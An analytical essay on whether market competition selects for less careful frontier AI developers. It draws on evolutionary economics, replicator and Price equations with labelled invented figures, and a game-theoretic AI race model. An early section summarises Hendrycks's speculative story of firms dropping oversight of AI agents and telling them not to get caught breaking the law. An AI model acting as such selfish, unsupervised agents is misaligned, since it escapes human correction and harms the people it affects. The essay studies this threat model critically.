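# Do markets select among AI companies? Competition, safety and the effect of a small oligopoly

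## The claim that selection acts on AI companies

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). These companies compete for customers, staff and capital. Each also decides how much to spend on safety, how long to test a model before releasing it, and how much the model may do without a person approving each step. Some writers think competition acts on those decisions roughly as natural selection acts on organisms. On this view, companies that take less care grow faster, their practices spread, and the industry ends up less careful than most of the people in it would choose. Other writers doubt that evolutionary reasoning applies well to an industry with so few companies.

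Companies that train and sell such models are called developers, and the few at the leading edge are frontier developers. As of October 2026, the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, compete with them, often by publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run a copy. The group is small because developing a state-of-the-art model is expensive. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February 2026 by an international panel of experts, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

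### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI is mainly about models and only secondarily about companies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and would tend to produce selfish AI agents. He uses "selfish" as biologists do, to describe an agent whose behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

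He builds on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Where all three hold, a population evolves by natural selection:

- variation: the members of the population differ from one another;
- inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later members resemble earlier ones;
- differential success, or differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

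None of the conditions requires genes, so in principle they apply to ideas, products and software. Hendrycks finds all three in AI. Militaries, firms and private users want different things from an agent and will adapt it to suit their needs. Developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, so a new model resembles older ones even when it is trained from scratch. People copy or imitate some models and abandon others.

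Hendrycks argues that competition between companies drives selection. In an illustrative story he labels speculative, firms at first check the work of their AI agents closely. They drop the checks after months without a correction, and eventually give the agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire. He argues that a firm that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law leaves it more options than a firm that tells its agent not to break the law, and generally does better. He writes that "companies and countries that resist or barter with these trends will simply be outcompeted".

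That sentence is about companies that use AI, whether or not they build it. He similarly claims that if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones, and those will win. His evidence is the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on explicit rules that a person could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models pick up abilities that their developers did not plan or foresee. With each step, performance improved and people understood less about how the systems work.

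That history shows a whole field giving up transparency for capability. It is much weaker evidence of selection between companies, because cautious and incautious developers both adopted the new methods, and no cautious developer had to go out of business for that to happen.

Hendrycks is definite about the effect of the number of competitors only at the extremes. He describes a favorable case in which a single laboratory sells human-level AI so cheaply that others have little reason to develop a rival, and its researchers' intentions determine what AI is like. He thinks this is very unlikely. At the other extreme, he expects strong evolutionary pressure if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is intense. An industry of five companies may have intense competition but little variety, and his paper gives no way to weigh these two factors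 against each other.

### The objection from central design

Critics object that a handful of centrally trained models is not a Darwinian population, because developers design each model, decide which ones to keep, and produce too few for natural selection to have much to act on.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the part of this objection that concerns design and put very little weight on the number of models. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as minimal. Following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that an evolving population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a paradigm case, variants arise in small undirected steps, traits pass only from parent to offspring, and nobody chooses the survivors. In AI development, by contrast, engineers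 make large planned changes, developers borrow from one another so freely that lines of descent tangle, and people decide which systems to build, approve and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich prefer a comparison with domestic animals. Breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. On this reading, Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the minimal sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately select the ones that kill most effectively.

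In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the breeding argument by shifting the subject from models to companies. A developer can select against selfish traits, but if this makes its agents less competitive, others may build the selfish kind, and the developer's restraint will achieve little. Similarly, a breeder who insists on docile dogs can shape the breed only while enough customers buy them to keep the kennel open.

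Boudry and Friederich accept that competing products in a market can meet the minimal conditions for selection, and that companies can jointly bring about a result that none of them intended. But they deny that the result must be a less safe technology. Airlines compete on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become safer, under strict regulation. If consumers, regulators and courts punish carelessness, competition works against careless companies. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

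The dispute about companies is therefore mostly about what customers and investors reward. The airline comparison has a weakness here, because passengers bear the risk of flying with a careless airline themselves and so have a strong reason to avoid it. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, are delayed, or are difficult to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that companies then have too little incentive to prevent them. In the extreme case, one developer creates a risk of catastrophe that everyone bears, and customers who switch to a more careful developer remain just as exposed to it.

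### The reply, in four premises

Stated for companies, the evolutionary argument runs as follows.

1. Developers differ in how much they spend on safety, how soon they release a model and how much autonomy they grant it.
2. These differences persist as routines, a company's settled ways of doing things, which the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter likened to genes.
3. The differences affect growth: developers that spend less on safety, release sooner or grant more autonomy win more customers and capital.
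4. The routines of the developers that grow fastest spread through the industry.

The unit of selection, the kind of thing whose differing success changes a population, is now the company or its routine. The argument holds even if people design every model with great foresight, because no single designer decides which companies prosper.

Premise 2 needs to be read strictly. Lewontin's 1970 wording, which Boudry and Friederich quote, requires success itself to be heritable, so a general likeness between parent and offspring is not enough. For a developer, this means that the habit that helped it grow last year must still be in place next year and still help.

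Writers differ most in how much they claim about premise 3. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company invests in responsible development only up to the point where the money would earn more elsewhere, and that spending on speed can earn more if coming first is more profitable than coming second. The argument assumes that safety work contributes less to speed than other available investments do, though it may contribute something. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments when speed provides decisive advantages". This claim is limited to cases where the advantage is decisive, and a lead of a few weeks may or may not be decisive.

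The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded. It says that firms that invest heavily in mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed", and that a firm that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have still voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes competition as a pressure on developers to accept risks they would prefer to avoid, but adds that it does not always reduce safety.

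The guarded wording is easier to defend but harder to test, because almost any market result is consistent with a claim about what "may" happen. The stronger wording predicts that developers that cut back on safety will grow faster than the others.

### Selection between firms and adaptation within them

Premise 4 covers two processes that can produce the same outcome. Selection between firms is change in an industry that occurs because some firms grow and others shrink or close. Suppose a street has two bakeries, one that opens at six and one that opens at nine. Commuters buy from the early one, the late one goes out of business, and the only bakery left opens at six, although neither baker changed hours. Adaptation within firms is change that occurs because firms alter their own routines. For example, the late baker notices the queue next door and starts opening at six too, and both shops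 stay in business.

The web browser, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology, went through both selection and adaptation. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer while Google's Chrome gained ground, which is selection between products. Microsoft stayed in business and adapted by shifting its efforts to another browser, Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Chrome. Hendrycks does not separate the two processes in his story about AI, in which companies that resist lose out and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones.

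According to Boudry and Friederich, copying between companies makes an industry less Darwinian. Copying does not make the industry any safer, because rivals can copy a routine as quickly as they can change their plans, while a routine that spreads through growth spreads only as fast as customers and capital move.

Having few firms plausibly weakens selection and strengthens adaptation. Selection requires firms that differ and grow at different rates. With only four or five firms, there are few differences to select among, and luck can decide which firms grow, an effect biologists call drift. Adaptation requires only a rival worth watching, and every rival is worth watching in an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each watches and reacts to the others.

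Having few developers could also help safety by making them easier to monitor, an argument reported in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). The paper considers a monopoly by one responsible developer preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. It also warns that the profit motive persists in companies that profess to put safety first, and that large investors such as Microsoft and Google may weaken that priority.

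### What would test each premise

Developers' published commitments and release decisions provide evidence about premises 1 and 2, because they show whether developers differ and whether the differences last once a rival moves ahead. When one developer relaxes a rule after another has done so, they also provide evidence about the copying in premise 4, though the timing alone cannot prove that the first change caused the second. Figures for customers, revenue and capital test premise 3 only if the growth is not explained by something other than safety policy, such as a better model.

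Evolutionary economics and the record of older industries cover longer periods and many more firms. They provide evidence on how durable routines are, whether firms with more successful routines grow, and whether buyers in other industries have rewarded or punished carelessness. This evidence can be used to test premises 2, 3 and 4, but applying it to AI relies on an analogy with industries such as aviation.

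Game-theoretic race models calculate when a developer would benefit from cutting safety, given assumptions about prizes, risks and the number of rivals. They can show that premise 3 is coherent and under what conditions it would hold, but not whether AI developers meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments put people in the position that such models describe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has participants choose between safe and unsafe development, and varies the maximum private risk across three treatments to find out whether the choice is driven by the level of risk, the participants' own attitude to risk or their standing in the race. This tests how people adapt to rivals, which is the second of the two processes in premise 4, but not whether customers and investors would shift their money to the less careful company.

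## How evolutionary economics explains which firms survive

Economists debated natural selection among firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In their textbooks they assumed that firms maximise profit, but close studies of real businesses suggested that managers often don't. Some economists answered that competition might fill an industry with profitable firms even if no manager could work out the most profitable course. In debating that answer, economists identified the conditions under which a firm's way of working can spread through its success.

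### Alchian: survival without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that "maximise profit" is useless as an instruction when the future is uncertain. Any action could lead to a range of profits, and the ranges for different actions overlap. A plan with a higher average return may also be riskier, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will earn more than a safer plan with a lower average.

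Firms nevertheless survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results. To make a profit, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard.

Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving, although none of the drivers planned well. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the traffic pattern changes even though no driver changes route.

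He argued that interviews with managers can miss the effects of competition. Suppose wages rise and every manager says he has not adjusted his workforce. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital may still fall, because firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. Similarly, AI executives could truthfully say that competition has never altered their safety policies even if it is changing the average policy across the industry.

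Luck makes it harder to infer good methods from a firm's survival. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival therefore does not prove that its methods are good unless we know how many firms started. The number of drivers also matters in the story of the travellers, because some among thousands will happen to take the right road, while perhaps none among five will.

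Alchian expected real firms to copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, rather than act at random. He thought they would do this partly because they cannot tell what caused the success, and partly because a manager who follows convention escapes blame if things go wrong. Some firms copy badly and find something better by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. His account includes adaptation within firms as well as selection between them.

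### Penrose's objection and Friedman's stronger claim

Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the analogy between firms and organisms in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that one process can explain another only if the two have enough in common. She thought organisms and firms do not, because people run firms for reasons. The analogy leaves out the entrepreneur's search for profit, which is a large part of why firms grow.

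Penrose also had a political objection, which Levallois thinks later commentators have consistently ignored. She argued that when economists describe a firm's growth as a law of nature, they draw attention away from human decisions, ethics and public policy, and make the outcome look inevitable. She cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener produces by sacrificing the buds around it.

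Alchian's argument can accommodate much of the first objection, since it allows managers to have any motives and depends only on which of them made money. The political objection is harder to dismiss. A developer that shortens its safety tests and blames the market has still made a decision, and a government could change which decisions are profitable. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics late in life and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

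In 1953 Milton Friedman used selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, which Alchian had set aside. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, whatever actually drives them. If they do not match, the firm will lose resources and "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from ..." (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*). He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit.

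*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* rightly calls Alchian's claim much milder than Friedman's, because Alchian expected selection to favour the better of the existing firms, not to find the best possible behaviour. If Alchian is right, an AI developer can spend more on safety than its shareholders would like and survive as long as it makes money against its actual rivals. Friedman's claim implies that competition should eventually remove any unprofitable precaution. The prediction that careful developers must disappear depends on something close to Friedman's claim.

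### Winter's two conditions

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral work at Yale, which appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). He built simple formal models of an industry in which competition acted on firms that followed different rules. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to depend on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman never mentioned.

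One condition is persistence, which premise 2 of the argument about AI developers also requires. A firm might guess its best level of output this year, earn a large profit, and make a new guess next year. It would then be richer but no more likely to guess well. Its profit came from a decision it has already abandoned, so that profit will not make good decisions more common in the industry.

Selection also depends on profitable firms expanding. If the owners of a profitable firm take the money out, or like running a small business, its way of working doesn't spread through growth. The industry's average can then change only if unprofitable firms fail or firms copy one another. Friedman assumed expansion when he wrote that a prospering firm acquires the resources to grow, but a firm may not use those resources.

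Conditions outside the firm must also stay stable for a while. A rule that earned a profit when capital was cheap may produce losses once capital becomes expensive. Alchian had already made this point with his example of petrol supplies that move, and he expected a new type of firm to become dominant only if new conditions lasted a very long time.

### Nelson and Winter's model

Richard Nelson and Winter built persistence and expansion into a general theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They dropped the assumption that a firm calculates its best course from a complete list of options. In their theory, a firm has certain capabilities and decision rules at any moment, and sometimes searches for better ones. The book's several models differ in detail, but a typical round runs as follows.

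1. Each firm begins with a certain productive capacity and a set of routines. It keeps the routines from the previous round unless it has a reason to change them, so they are what it inherits from its own past.
2. The firms produce and sell. Because their routines differ, their costs differ, and some earn more than others at the going price.
3. A firm with satisfactory profits carries on as before. A firm with disappointing profits starts to search.
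4. The searching firm either tries a variation on its present methods or looks at what its rivals do and copies them. Chance affects what it finds, and it switches only if the new method looks more profitable than the old one.
5. Profitable firms put earnings into new capacity, and unprofitable ones shrink. The next round begins from the new sizes and routines.

This is a Markov process, meaning that the odds of what happens next depend only on the industry's present state. Nelson and Winter simulated such models on computers to study, among other things, how industries respond to changes in the prices of labour and capital, and how new techniques produce economic growth.

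Individual firms adapt in the fourth step, and the market selects among them in the fifth. Under the third step, a careful AI developer that is doing well has no reason to search, and will probably stay careful. Pressure to drop a precaution falls first on developers whose results disappoint them, even if the precaution had nothing to do with those results.

### What firms copy and what competes

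Nelson and Winter likened routines to genes, but in their model firms earn profits and grow, which raises the question of whether competition selects routines or firms. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) summarises the tradition as holding that competition selects firms, which have lasting differences in capability and receive the profits and losses.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, answer that routines and firms play different roles in the same process, which they describe with two terms from the philosophy of biology. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene. An interactor is something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, such as an animal. Its success or failure determines which replicators become more common. In an industry, routines are the replicators and firms are the interactors. If the early-opening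 bakery from the previous section prospers, the shop grows and the habit of opening at six spreads.

To count as a replicator, a routine must meet four conditions. The original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original, the information that makes them alike must come from the original, and both must exist afterwards. A testing procedure meets all four if an engineer moves to a new company and sets it up there while her old employer still uses it. Hodgson and Knudsen name staff changing jobs as one of the main ways routines spread, along with consultants and rules imposed by a government or an employers' association.

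Their test for an interactor is more formal. Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that *i* expires if *j* expires, and let ε be a small positive number. A firm *w* with a set of routines *R* has to meet at least these conditions:

- for every routine *r* in *R*, *p*(*r*, *w*) ≥ 1 − ε, so that the firm's own routines almost certainly die with it;
- every routine in *R* is part of the firm's structure and deals with the outside world through the firm;
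- for every other replicator or interactor *x*, both *p*(*x*, *w*) and *p*(*w*, *x*) are below ε, so that neither depends on the other for survival;
- the firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect in a given environment.

Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that firms typically meet the conditions. A team inside a firm usually fails the third, because it breaks up when the firm goes bankrupt. By this reasoning, a developer's safety team does not compete in its own right, and the future of its methods, however good, depends largely on how the whole company fares. An acquired firm's routines can survive a takeover, though seldom intact.

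The third condition seems less likely to hold for AI developers than for bakeries. A developer that relies on one large technology company for both computing power and investment might not outlive its backer. If so, selection may be acting on the two firms together. Hodgson and Knudsen allow that joint ventures and other groups of firms may be interactors.

### Whether firms inherit anything

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that selection can act on firms' routines even though firms do not have offspring in any ordinary sense. It can occur when some routines fall out of use and others remain, or when firms copy some routines more than others.

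Routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately. Firms can also pass on acquired changes, which organisms mostly cannot. If there are too many arbitrary changes, a firm's success no longer preserves the trait that produced it, and selection stops working. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman therefore look for selection among deeply embedded, durable rules. Hodgson and Knudsen consider it an empirical question whether copying in the economy is accurate enough for selection to work.

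Even Nelson came to doubt the value of starting from biology. In a 2007 exchange that Levallois describes, he argued that economists should study closely how industries change and build their theories from what they observe. Hodgson and Knudsen replied that it was sounder to start with a theory that captures the main features of the process and derive testable hypotheses from it. With either method, studying the AI industry means tracking a particular routine through it.

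### Testing time before release

Evidence that a developer's routine for testing new models persists comes from how it behaves in similar circumstances over several releases. Hodgson and Knudsen define a routine as a disposition to respond to cues, which exists even when nobody is acting on it, much as an office's weekday routines exist on a Sunday. The time spent testing before a release can therefore change while the routine stays the same. A developer might test for ten weeks when no rival is close and for three when one has just launched a product, following the same routine of keeping up with the competition in both cases.

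In Alchian's account, firms copy what successful firms have in common without knowing what made them successful. AI developers can see when a rival releases a model and how well it sells, but they see less of the testing done before release. If the developer with the best model also happens to test briefly, others may shorten their own tests, even though customers chose the model for its quality.

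A short test is also easier to copy than a thorough one. Hodgson and Knudsen report that organisations usually need personal advice and contact, as well as written instructions, to adopt a complex routine. A developer that wants to match a rival's thorough testing may therefore have to hire people who know how to do it, whereas it can match a rival's faster release by bringing its own release date forward. Copying could therefore shorten testing across the industry even if customers had no preference either way. A legal minimum for testing would work against this, since governments can also spread routines.

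An earlier release can help a developer expand by bringing in revenue sooner, which it can spend on computing power, staff and sales. But AI companies don't rely only on profits from their models. Google and Meta can fund AI development from advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised large sums from investors. Friedman treated such outside resources as an exception. They can weaken selection by sustaining a developer whose methods lose money. They can also speed it up, because a developer with generous investors can expand before it earns a profit. Its growth then depends on which methods investors expect to be profitable, and they may be wrong about whether short testing is.

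### Can a developer's leaders reverse a routine overnight?

Unlike an animal, which cannot change its genes, a chief executive can choose to double or halve a company's testing period. If leaders make such changes often, the evolutionary argument fails because Winter's persistence condition is not met.

Leaders choose their company's policy, but they cannot choose how customers and investors respond to it. Suppose one developer goes from six weeks of testing to twelve, loses contracts to faster rivals, and returns to six. Another goes from six weeks to three, gains those contracts, and stays at three. Both made their decisions deliberately, yet after a few years short testing has become the norm. Similarly, if the drivers in Alchian's story could change roads whenever they liked, still only those who ended up on the road with petrol would keep going.

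The reply works when the cost of a policy appears before the company's leaders change their minds again and is large enough to harm the company. A company with ample profits or patient owners can keep an expensive precaution for years. A precaution that all its rivals also take puts it at no disadvantage, because it competes only with them. The reply can also become circular if the only evidence that the market favoured a cut in testing is that the cut lasted.

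It is also easier to cut a routine overnight than to restore one. A routine depends on many people whose habits fit together, and newcomers have to learn their part in it. A chief executive can cancel a round of testing in an afternoon, but if the testers have since left, rebuilding the routine may take many months.

Managers may also change a firm's routines before competition forces them to. Hodgson and Knudsen use the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selection" for the way managers keep or drop routines based on how effective they think they are. A chief executive who is sure that long testing will drive customers away may shorten it before any have left. If rivals reason the same way, testing gets shorter across the industry even though no careful developer has lost business. Penrose's objection is strongest here, because the cause is what managers believe about competition.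 They could find out whether they were right only if some developer kept the longer tests and the others could see whether its customers stayed.

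## What selection can do when only a few firms compete

Economists can use two equations from evolutionary biology to measure how much of an industry's change comes from selection between firms and how much from adaptation within them. The worked examples use invented firms and figures to illustrate the equations and are not estimates for any AI developer.

### How fast market shares move

The replicator equation is a rule by which a firm's market share grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the industry average. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, write it in a form that suits yearly figures:

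*s*′ = *s* × *w* / *W*

Here *s* is a firm's market share this year and *s*′ is its share next year. The firm's growth factor, *w*, is 1.2 if it grows by 20 percent, and *W* is the average growth factor of all firms, weighted by their shares. A firm that grows more slowly than average loses share even if its sales are rising.

Suppose a fast developer and a cautious one each start with half the market. The fast one's sales grow by a factor of 1.2 a year and the cautious one's by 1.1, so the average in the first year is 1.15. After one year the fast developer's share is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.15, or about 52 percent. After five years it is about 61 percent, and after twenty years 85 percent. The cautious developer's share falls to 15 percent over those twenty years, even though its sales grow every year and end almost seven times as large.

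The number of firms does not appear in the equation, so fifty fast developers together and fifty cautious ones together would also end up with 61 and 39 percent of the market after five years. But the firms must differ for selection to have an effect. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applies to competing firms an idea from the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, that the average behaviour of a population changes faster the more its members differ. If all developers spent the same share of their budget on safety, differences in growth could not change the average share.

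Holm and colleagues point out that the markets for customers, staff and capital may reward different things. A cautious developer might lose customers to a faster rival but find it easier to hire researchers. Firms also depend on their partners. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019) note that the pure replicator model has had little empirical support, and show in an extended version that a weak firm can expand because its partners are strong.

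### Luck in a small industry

Growth in the example is regular, but luck could raise or lower each developer's growth every year, independently of the other's and of past years. If the effect of luck has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log growth, it multiplies a developer's growth factor by between 0.74 and 1.35 in about two years out of three.

Over five years, the fast developer's advantage adds up to 5 × ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.44 in log terms. The standard deviation of the gap between the two developers due to luck is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, more than twice the advantage. The fast developer therefore has only about a 68 percent chance of being ahead after five years. That chance would take about 64 years to reach 95 percent.

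When there are many firms of each kind, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The table gives the chance that the fast kind's average log growth is higher than the other kind's.

| Firms of each kind | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 68% | 82% |
| 2 | 61% | 74% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is due to drift. Drift depends on the number of companies because it comes from events that hit a whole company at once, such as a failed training run or the departure of a research team. Individual customers' whims average out, since a developer may have millions of customers.

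Drift in an oligopoly weakens the link between a developer's routines and its survival. This gives developers a better chance of surviving with routines the market disfavours, such as caution in a market that favours speed or carelessness in one that favours caution. The winner's routines then account for a large part of the industry, whether or not they helped it succeed.

Drift matters less when the advantage is large compared with the luck. If the two developers grew by factors of 3 and 2, with the same luck as before, the faster one would be ahead after five years about 98 percent of the time. Selection can therefore be reliable even in a duopoly if one way of working leads to much faster growth than the other.

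Studies of firms in general suggest that luck plays a large part in growth. According to the survey *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice*, most econometric work finds that corporate growth rates are random. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes how some economists have modelled growth as if a firm's strategy and management played no part in it. AI may be different because the industry is young. In the model in *Systematic Differences* (2017), growth can have a systematic component early in an industry's history but looks random for much of the time afterwards.

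A long lead may also be luck, as with Alchian's coin-tossers. *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) shows that lasting differences in profit can be very likely even among firms that started out identical. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) uses 44 years of data on American companies to find out how long a firm must do well before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The market for AI models offers far fewer years and companies to study.

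### Growing and shrinking, or changing

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, splits the change in an industry's average into selection between firms and adaptation within them:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*/*W*, *z*) + E[(*w*/*W*) × Δ*z*]

Here *z* is the percentage of its budget that a firm spends on safety, and Δ*z* is the change in that percentage over the year. The first term, the covariance between a firm's relative growth and *z*, measures selection between firms. The second term is the average change within firms, with more weight given to firms that grew more. Both terms weight firms by their starting market shares.

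Without luck, suppose the same two developers have equal shares and the same growth factors as before. The cautious one spends 10 percent on safety and the fast one 4 percent, so average safety spending is 7 percent.

1. Relative growth is 1.2/1.15 = 1.043 for the fast developer and 1.1/1.15 = 0.957 for the cautious one. If neither changes its budget, the average falls by 0.13 percentage points in the first year.
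2. If the cautious developer then cuts its budget from 10 to 7 percent, the second term is 0.5 × 0.957 × (−3). That alone lowers the average by 1.43 points.

The cut has eleven times the effect of a year's selection. Selection alone would need about twelve years to lower the average as far.

The two terms differ so much because there are few firms. With fifty developers of each kind, selection would still lower the average by 0.13 points, but a single cautious developer's cut would lower it by only 0.03. All fifty cautious developers would have to make the same cut to lower the average by 1.43 points, whereas in a duopoly one firm's decision is enough. The fast developer in a duopoly could likewise raise the average by 1.57 points by increasing its budget from 4 to 7 percent.

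Market exit has a large effect. If the cautious developer closed and the fast one took over its customers, the average would drop from 7 to 4. But the cautious developer in the example is growing by 10 percent a year and has no reason to close. It can copy its rival this year or next, whereas an exit requires a company to fail. An industry of five companies cannot have many failures.

Imitation also reduces the differences between firms that selection acts on, and can eliminate them if two firms copy each other closely enough. After the cut, the two budgets are 3 points apart instead of 6, so selection has about half as much effect the following year if the growth factors stay the same.

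Data on productivity suggest that this balance is common. Andersen and Holm (2014) report in *The signs of change in economic evolution* that selection often accounts for a relatively small share of productivity change, while in biology changes within members are many times smaller than the effect of selection. They give two reasons not to dismiss selection. First, studies use whole firms as the unit, though individual routines might be a better one. Second, managers may change their firms because they feel competitive pressure. If so, selection influences the second term indirectly.

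The Price equation cannot show whether they did. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies a version of it to organisations that use AI agents, and stresses that it rests on covariances and assumes nothing about causes. The 1.43 points would be the same if the cautious developer had copied its rival, given in to an investor, or found a cheaper way to run the same tests. In the last case, its models might be no less safe than before.

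### Han's race model

A model of why firms copy one another has to include what they gain from copying. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents such a model using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players imitate those who do well.

In the basic version, two developers race to complete a piece of AI development. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish, pays a safety cost *c* in each round, and shares each round's market revenue, *b*, with its rival. An unsafe developer avoids the safety cost and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes a larger share of the revenue. The first to finish also wins a prize, *B*, which the two split if they finish together. In the main examples, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *s* is 1.5 and *B* is 10,000.

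Unsafe work carries two risks. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability is proportionally lower if it is unsafe only part of the time. Its unsafe work may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

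The strategies spread through a population of *Z* developers, whose success is their average payoff from racing one another. From time to time developer A compares its payoff with that of developer B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*B − *f*A)))

where *f*A and *f*B are their payoffs. If β is zero, A in effect tosses a coin. If β is large, A almost always copies a more successful developer and almost never a less successful one. Very rarely, a developer tries another strategy at random. Game theorists call this process selection, but no developer grows or closes. All the change comes from adaptation within firms, the kind that the Price example found to be powerful when firms are few.

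#### Where unsafe play spreads

The results depend on how near the prize is. In a short race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 a round, which dwarfs the ordinary revenue of 4. Leaving out everything except the prize, two safe developers earn *B*/2*W* each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn *s* times as much, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better with safe work if

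*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

which is 0.33 when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

Safe work needs a much higher setback risk to spread, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race and gets almost nothing. It earns *B*/2*W* against another safe developer and roughly zero against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer can expect (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Adding up each side gives the condition for safe work to be the likelier of the two to take over the population:

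*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

For the same speed advantage, this threshold is 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work spreads even though all the developers would earn more if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Above 0.78, safe work spreads and also pays the group better. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and pays the group better. They call this range the innovation zone and advise against restricting unsafe work there.

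That advice is based only on the developers' own payoffs. It ignores accidents that harm the public but not developers, so it can favor unsafe work that puts everyone else at risk. Han and colleagues did test a version of the model in which a setback also costs safe rivals some or all of their earnings. The thresholds for the short race stayed the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race earns little that a setback could take away.

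In a long race of a million rounds, the prize is so distant that ordinary revenue matters more. Speed then matters little, and unsafe work spreads only if both a setback and discovery are unlikely. Conditional safety also becomes useful, because a rival can exploit a conditionally safe developer for only one round. In the short race, that one round is enough to lose the prize. If unsafe work is never discovered, always-safe developers in the long race resist it only when the setback risk is above about 0.64, according to the paper's formulas, while conditionally safe developers resist it above 0.25. The long race also has a dilemma zone, but it is reversed, with caution spreading even though developers would earn more from unsafe work.

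Competition among AI developers has features of both races. Developers earn revenue from each new model, as in the long race. But if their leaders believe a decisive prize is only a few years away, the developers may behave as if they were in the short one.

### The model with four or five firms

The number of firms enters the model as both the number of developers in each race and the number in the population they imitate.

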